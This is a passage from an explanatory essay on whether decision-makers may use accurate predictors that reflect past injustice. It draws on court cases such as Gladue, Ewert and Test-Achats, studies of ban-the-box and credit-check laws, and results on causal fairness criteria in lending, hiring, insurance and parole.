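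European law still prohibits indirect discrimination and has added duties for developers. The EU's AI Act classifies many systems for hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk. It requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act does not settle whether an accurate record of unjustly low incomes is such a bias. That depends on whether using the record would be unlawful discrimination, and therefore on whether its use can be justified.

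### Predicting from race or sex itself

Decision-makers who predict directly from race or sex face much stricter rules, and accuracy alone usually doesn't justify doing so. Duane Buck's Texas jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he was likely to commit further violence. His own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck probably wouldn't, but whose report listed being Black as a factor that increased the probability. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the lawyer had performed incompetently and that this had harmed Buck's case. It objected that the evidence encouraged jurors to punish Buck for who he was rather than what he had done. That objection would apply whether or not race was correlated with violence, and whatever the cause of any correlation.

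US courts are more tolerant of distinctions based on sex than race, and the state may draw them if they are substantially related to an important aim. In *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), the armed forces gave married men benefits for their wives automatically, but a married woman had to prove that her husband depended on her. Sex accurately predicted who had a dependent spouse, and the Supreme Court focused on how accurate it was. Hellman thinks the Court should have asked why fewer women had dependent spouses. The reason was probably that injustice had kept women out of work, so the state should not have relied on the correlation. By contrast, injustice probably doesn't explain why men tend to be able to do more chin-ups, and courts generally allow different fitness standards for men and women.

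Hellman's account explains this pair of cases well, but it is partly a proposal for reform, since the Court did not give this reason in *Frontiero*. Adopting it would also change how courts treat risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that took the defendant's sex into account. The court reasoned that including sex made the tool more accurate and did not violate due process, but it did not decide whether including sex violated equal protection.

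Women commit fewer violent crimes than men, so ignoring sex could keep low-risk women in prison longer. On Hellman's approach, a court would first ask whether injustice probably caused the difference. If it didn't, the presumption against using sex doesn't apply, though Hellman accepts that there may be other objections.

A Jotwell review of Hellman's article suggests that a strong enough state interest could override the principle. A risk factor that correlates with race might be permissible if it robustly predicts reoffending. The reviewer thinks criminal history would qualify but unemployment might not. That would make the principle much weaker for accurate predictors, where it matters most.

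In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice restricted the use of sex in insurance without needing to decide whether women live longer because of biology, work or habits. An EU directive had let member states allow different premiums for men and women if the statistics supported them. The Court struck down this exception because it had no time limit and so conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have not been allowed to use sex to set individual premiums in new contracts.

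Insurers may still use some other traits that correlate with sex. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a car insurer may consider engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because a powerful engine is a risk factor in its own right. The insurer may not consider a driver's height or weight, which would mostly be stand-ins for sex.

### Victims of domestic abuse

Laws on domestic abuse come closer to Hellman's principle because they protect people from the consequences of a specific wrong, whatever group they belong to. Many US states forbid insurers to refuse people or charge them more because they have suffered abuse, even if abuse accurately predicts claims. These laws would protect Amy, whose insurer wanted to raise her premium because her partner was violent.

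Laws that forbid insurers to discriminate against victims of abuse don't always protect them from the effects of that abuse. Washington State's law forbids insurers to charge someone a different rate for being a victim, but lets them consider medical conditions. Suppose Amy's partner leaves her with a permanent head injury that shortens her life expectancy. Her life insurer can count the injury against her, just as it could if she had fallen off a ladder.

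The statute therefore distinguishes, roughly as Eidelson does, between the wrong itself and a trait that results from it. Hellman's principle would count against raising Amy's premium in both cases.

### Indigenous offenders in Canada

Canadian criminal law raises a harder problem because the same unjust background can help an offender at sentencing and harm him in prison. The Criminal Code tells judges to consider every reasonable alternative to imprisonment, with particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders. In *R. v. Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges must consider the background factors that may have helped bring an Indigenous person before the court. These include poverty, poor education, unemployment, substance abuse and family breakdown, which the Court connected with a history of dislocation and discrimination. This background can reduce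 an offender's blame for a crime, though it does not guarantee a shorter sentence.

In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the same court added that offenders do not have to prove that their background caused the crime. It thought that requiring such proof ignored how the effects of collective injustice pass between generations and how hard they are to trace in one person's life. Like the claimants in *Essop*, offenders do not have to show exactly how the injustice affected them. But their background still has to bear on how much they are to blame or on which sentence would suit them.

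But unemployment, poor education and substance abuse also predict reoffending. Suppose two men commit the same robbery. The first, who is not Indigenous, gets four years. The second, who is Indigenous, gets three because the judge considers the poverty and disrupted schooling that followed his parents' forced removal to a residential school. In prison, a risk tool adds points to the second man's score for his lack of qualifications and work. Canadian prisoners can usually apply for full parole after a third of their sentence, and most must be released under supervision after two-thirds. If the first man gets parole as soon as he can and the second man's score prevents it, the first leaves after 16 months and the second after 24.

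The judge's and the parole board's decisions are consistent, because the judge was deciding how much punishment the man deserved and the board was deciding how dangerous he was. A harsh childhood can make someone both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend. But the board's decision more than cancels the reduction the judge thought the man deserved.

*Ewert v. Canada* (2018) addressed only part of this problem. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools, tested mostly on non-Indigenous people, that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. By law, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty because it had known of concerns about the tools for years and kept using them without checking whether they worked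 for Indigenous prisoners. The Court did not find that the tools were inaccurate, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

If research had shown that the tools were equally accurate for Indigenous prisoners, the argument that succeeded for Ewert would have failed. But the conflict with *Gladue* would have remained, because an accurate tool can still raise a prisoner's score for traits that injustice helped to produce.

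In 2019, Parliament addressed the conflict more directly by requiring prison officials, when making decisions about Indigenous offenders, to consider the systemic and background factors that affect Indigenous people. When officials assess an offender's risk, however, they may consider these factors only if doing so could lower it. This rule is close to a legal version of Hellman's principle.

The rule's effect depends on what counts as considering a background factor. An official who raises the man's score because his parents were removed to a residential school clearly breaks the rule. But the rule may not cover a tool that adds a point because he has never held a job, without recording why. If it doesn't, he could still lose his parole.

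## Excluding, adjusting or outweighing an unjustly caused trait

Suppose the second prisoner in the parole example scores 11 on the risk tool, and three of those points come from his lack of qualifications and work. The board paroles prisoners who score 9 or less. If the board doesn't want the effects of injustice to keep him in prison, it could respond in four ways.

The board could exclude the trait. Without the three points, the prisoner scores 8 and gets parole. This answers Hellman's objection directly, because the board no longer holds an effect of the injustice against him.

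The board could adjust the trait by removing the part it attributes to injustice. If it thinks the prisoner would have avoided two of the points had the state not removed his parents, it gives him a 9. This addresses the complaint behind counterfactual fairness. Unlike exclusion, adjustment still counts a poor work record against a prisoner who had every opportunity. But the board has to know what would have happened without the injustice.

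The board could keep the prisoner's score at 11 but raise the limit to 11 for Indigenous prisoners. This suits Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality, because the board can set the limit according to its effect on the group, without examining anyone's history. The higher limit also helps Indigenous prisoners whom the injustice hardly affected.

Or it could keep both the score and the limit but respond to a high score differently, for example with a supervised job outside prison instead of more months inside. Hellman's principle gives little reason to object to using a prediction to help someone.

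### Removing criminal records from job applications

Legislators have tried exclusion on a large scale through "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job applications, though employers can still check later in hiring. Supporters hope the laws will help people with records, particularly Black men. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026), which favours such laws, argues that discrimination against people with records perpetuates racial discrimination.

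Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested what employers do when job applications don't ask about criminal convictions. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on the question took effect there in 2015. Each pair of applications had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and the researchers randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. The bans didn't affect companies that had never asked about convictions, so the researchers could subtract the change in the racial gap at those companies from the change at companies that had to remove the question.

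Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without one than applicants with one. White applicants to these employers received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans on asking, and 43% more afterward. An earlier version of the study, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), found some support for the explanations that employers may have called back fewer Black applicants without a record and more white applicants with one.

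Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by what one believes about their group. Agan and Starr think these employers' beliefs were exaggerated, and a rough calculation supports them. They cite an estimate that 25% of Black people in the United States have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. In their experiment, employers that asked about convictions called back about 13.6% of applicants without one and 8.4% of those with one. An employer that didn't ask, but assumed the correct conviction rate for each group, would call back 12.3% of Black applicants and 13.3% of white applicants, so white applicants would get only 8% more callbacks. For such assumptions to widen the gap from 7% to 43%, employers would have to believe that about two-thirds of Black applicants and no white applicants had a conviction.

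The calculation is crude because conviction rates are higher among men, and because an employer who picks a few people from a long list can turn a small difference in expected risk into a large difference in callbacks.

A callback also may not lead to a job, and studies of employment disagree. NBER's *Does 'Ban the Box' Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* reports Doleac and Hansen's study of men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree between 2004 and 2014. They found that ban-the-box policies reduced the probability of employment by 5.1% for Black men and 2.9% for Hispanic men.

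*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the period to 2019 and found no systematic effect on men with little education, whatever their race. It found a fall for young Black men up to 2014, but this came mostly from laws that covered only state employees, and Kaestner and Wang thought the effect of those laws was implausibly large. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen coded the laws. The survey Doleac and Hansen used still gave a similar estimate, but a much larger survey showed no significant effect.

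These results are compatible with the experiment. Kaestner and Wang point out that the laws are hard to enforce, and 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul asked the question in 2016 despite a ban. An average for all young Black men can also hide gains for those with convictions and losses for those without. So there is good evidence that some employers use race in place of a missing record, but only weak evidence that this reduces Black men's employment overall.

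In *Ban-the-Box "Statistical Discrimination" Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions*, the National Employment Law Project disputes the lesson that people draw from such research and calls statistical discrimination an often misleading concept. It argues that, in practice, employers will often assume that young Black men have been in trouble with the law unless they can indicate otherwise. The organization may be right about who is to blame, but legislators still have to expect employers to behave this way. In a research brief on their experiment, Agan and Starr suggest combining the bans with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with larger tax credits for hiring people with records.

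### Banning credit checks

Several US states ban employers from using credit reports in hiring, partly because minority applicants have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans reduced job-finding rates for Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points and increased involuntary separations, such as dismissals, among newly hired Black workers by 4 points.

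Bartik and Nelson estimate that other screening tools, such as interviews, are much less reliable for Black applicants, with random errors whose standard deviation is about 60% higher than for white applicants. Removing a credit report therefore leaves employers with worse information about Black applicants than about white ones. This explanation doesn't require prejudice or exaggerated beliefs.

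Suppose ability has the same average among white and Black applicants, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and an employer hires anyone whose expected ability is at least 0.8 above average. The errors in credit reports have a standard deviation of 1 for everyone. The errors in interviews have a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for Black applicants. A white applicant and a Black applicant each score 2 above average on both measures. An employer who weighs the evidence correctly expects the white applicant's ability to be 1.33 above average and the Black applicant's to be 1.16 above, and hires both. Without the credit reports, the employer expects 1.00 and 0.56, and hires only the white applicant.

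The effect of a ban thus depends on how reliable the deleted trait is compared with the remaining evidence. *Deleting a Signal* notes that this relative reliability need not follow group averages. A ban can still hurt a group with worse average credit, because its members with good credit lose their best way to prove themselves.

Other studies show that some people gain from the bans. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) found that the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses, and that those who found work stayed in it longer. *No More Credit Score* (Shoag, 2016) reports higher employment in areas with the lowest credit scores, but employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse. *The Unintended Consequences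 of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) found that vacancies fell less in occupations where employers had other common signals of ability.

If injustice damaged Darnell's credit, a ban on using credit history may help him, but it may also harm his neighbour, who suffered the same discrimination and still paid every bill on time.

### Algorithms that cannot see race

A manager can guess an applicant's race from a name and act on exaggerated beliefs about that group, but an algorithm that receives neither names nor race can't. It can still use other traits that correlate with a missing trait as substitutes for it.

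This could happen in the city with two possible histories, where 600 of 1,000 minority applicants and 200 of 1,000 majority applicants live in the east. Half of the people in the east and a fifth of those in the west have a low income. Suppose 30% of low-income applicants and 10% of the others would default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 18%. If a law forbids the lender to use income, its model might use addresses instead and assign a risk of 20% to everyone in the east and 14% to everyone in the west.

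| Predictor | Minority applicants refused | Majority applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 380 | 260 |
| Address | 600 | 200 |

Excluding income leads the lender to refuse 220 more minority applicants, even though the model has no information about race. Half of the 600 have an adequate income but can no longer benefit from it. If segregation put their families in the east, Hellman's objection still applies, because their addresses are also effects of injustice.

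If the lender deleted addresses too, it would estimate everyone's risk at 16.4% and approve everyone. A more cautious lender with a limit of 15% would approve nobody.

Software may substitute other traits for a missing one more thoroughly than people do. Agan and Starr also varied whether applicants had a one-year employment gap and whether they had a high school diploma or an equivalency certificate. Neither significantly affected callbacks, although both could be signs of a criminal record. A model trained to predict convictions would use both traits if they improved its predictions.

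Hiding race doesn't prevent discriminatory effects, as the red-car example illustrated, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus on this. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of applications from Black job-seekers went to positions where the hiring algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal scrutiny. These disparities don't show what deleting a predictor would do. Neither does the experiment on criminal records, because the employers in it could see applicants' names.

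### Keeping the best prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in the economics paper *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should change only how one uses a prediction, not how one makes it. Suppose a college wants students who will get good grades and also wants to admit more Black students. However many Black and white students it admits, it will get the best grades by choosing those in each group with the highest predicted grades, so it needs the most accurate ranking within each group. How much it values diversity should affect only how far down each ranking it goes.

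*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a test of this argument on data from a national survey that followed students from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000. The sample included 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. Two models predicted which students would have a college grade average below 2.75, one with race as an input and one without it. A third model used data that the researchers had altered so that Black and white students had the same average on every high school predictor.

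The researchers then compared simulated classes in which 14% of the students had low grades. Black students made up 19% of the class chosen with the model that used race, 11% with the altered data, and 7% with the model that ignored race. Altering the data to equalise the averages is a simple kind of adjustment, so the result counts against both it and exclusion.

The model that ignored race did worst because high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. It rated some Black students as high risks when they were among the safest tenth. The article gives the example of two applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, a college entrance exam. One comes from a rich suburb of Chicago with some of the country's best public schools, and the other from a poor and violent part of the city. The second has probably overcome more to get the same score, but a model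 without data on their backgrounds treats the scores alike.

The test included few Black students, and the survey data had no SAT scores. All the students had already got into college, so the models might work differently for other applicants. The argument also depends on grades being the right outcome to predict. Since 2023, US law has largely prevented colleges from using race in this way.

The argument also has a philosophical limit because it assumes that fairness is only about results, whereas Hellman cares about the reasons for a decision as well. A college that keeps the best prediction still counts an applicant's bad school against her when it ranks her within her group. A lower cut-off for the group may make up for this on average, but not necessarily for her.

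Accuracy is easier to defend when better predictions reduce the total burden. According to the same article, if New York City had followed a model's predictions instead of its judges', it could have jailed 42% fewer people awaiting trial without more missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants accounted for nearly 90% of jail stays, so they would have gained most.

### The cost of meeting causal criteria

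Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues prove a more general result in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. For several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, they show that a policy that meets the criterion is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer some other available policy.

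One simulation models a college with 100,000 applicants, where race influences test scores through educational opportunities and the admissions committee knows only each applicant's race and score. All the committee members want students who will graduate, but they differ in how much they value admitting students from the disadvantaged group. None of them counts membership in that group against an applicant. For each fairness criterion tested, another policy produces more graduates and admits more students from the disadvantaged group than the policy chosen under that criterion.

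In this example, counterfactual fairness has the especially odd consequence that the college must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their score. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. Her chance must be the same as if she had belonged to the other group. Nobody knows exactly what she would have scored then, and if she might have got any score, her chance in that case is an average of the chances of everyone in the other group. Since nobody has a chance above 90%, the average can be 90% only if everyone in that group has a 90% chance. The same requirement then gives everyone in her own group a 90% chance too.

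The earlier loan example avoids this result because it assumes that discrimination cost every minority applicant exactly $6,000, so each had one definite counterfactual income. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept that the argument fails when changing a person's race shifts their score by a fixed amount, but think such cases are rare. That seems right, since discrimination deprives some people of a career and affects others very little.

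The general theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on how to rank people within each group and on whom it would be beneficial to admit, and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity. "Almost always" means that the exceptions are coincidences, like a randomly thrown dart landing on one exact point. It doesn't indicate the size of the loss, which could be tiny.

The theorem also leaves out some of the people the policy affects. It covers people with preferences about the admitted class as a whole, but not an applicant who would get in only under a lottery, or someone who values causal fairness for its own sake. The policies that do better may also need different cut-offs for each group, which the law may forbid.

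Causal equal protection may avoid the problem because, when applied to forecasts, it compares only the average risks of the two groups. The theorem's result on path-specific fairness applies only when the criterion must hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant, so it doesn't cover a comparison of overall averages. A college might be able to equalise the average chances by setting a separate cut-off for each group, without ignoring test scores. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to impose counterfactual fairness on every admissions decision, but a weaker objection to causal tests in general.

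### When leniency harms the person it favours

An accurate prediction matters most when a favourable decision can harm the person who receives it. Suppose buying a house would leave Darnell $30,000 better off than renting if he keeps up his payments. If he defaults and the lender forecloses, he would lose his deposit and damage his credit, leaving him $60,000 worse off. On average, the loan benefits him if his risk of default is below one in three. But the lender loses money on any loan with a default risk above 18%.

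If his risk is 25%, a refusal protects the lender but harms him. A higher limit for victims of discrimination or a public guarantee covering the lender's losses would help him. If his risk is 40%, the loan would leave him $6,000 worse off on average, so approving it would probably add to the harm employers have already done him.

Excluding or adjusting Darnell's income makes it harder to tell whether a loan would hurt him. Suppose he earns $34,000 and would have earned $40,000 without discrimination. A lender that uses the adjusted figure will calculate a lower risk, but he will still have to make the payments out of $34,000. If the lender instead uses his actual income and accepts a higher level of risk, it can still see how risky the loan is and refuse it if it would hurt him.

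The studies of credit checks give mixed evidence on how often leniency backfires. Bartik and Nelson's finding about involuntary separations suggests that some workers who got jobs under the bans soon lost them. But the financially distressed workers whom Friedberg and colleagues studied kept their new jobs for longer. These findings may have little bearing on mortgages, because losing a job is usually less harmful than losing a house.

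Changing the consequences of a prediction can help even when the risk is 40%. A smaller loan, or insurance that covers the payments if Darnell loses his job, would make default less likely. Charging every borrower the same interest rate would spread the cost of risky loans, much as a single premium did for Amy and the insurer's other customers. The single rate would reduce Darnell's own risk only to the extent that it lowered his payments.

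This approach is less useful when there are few places to give out. An employer with one vacancy has to turn the other applicants away, although it might offer some of them training. The parole board has more freedom. The three points for the prisoner's lack of qualifications and work also show what help he needs, and a course and a supervised job might lower his risk as well as his score. If nobody funds them, the board still has to decide whether to release him with a score of 11.
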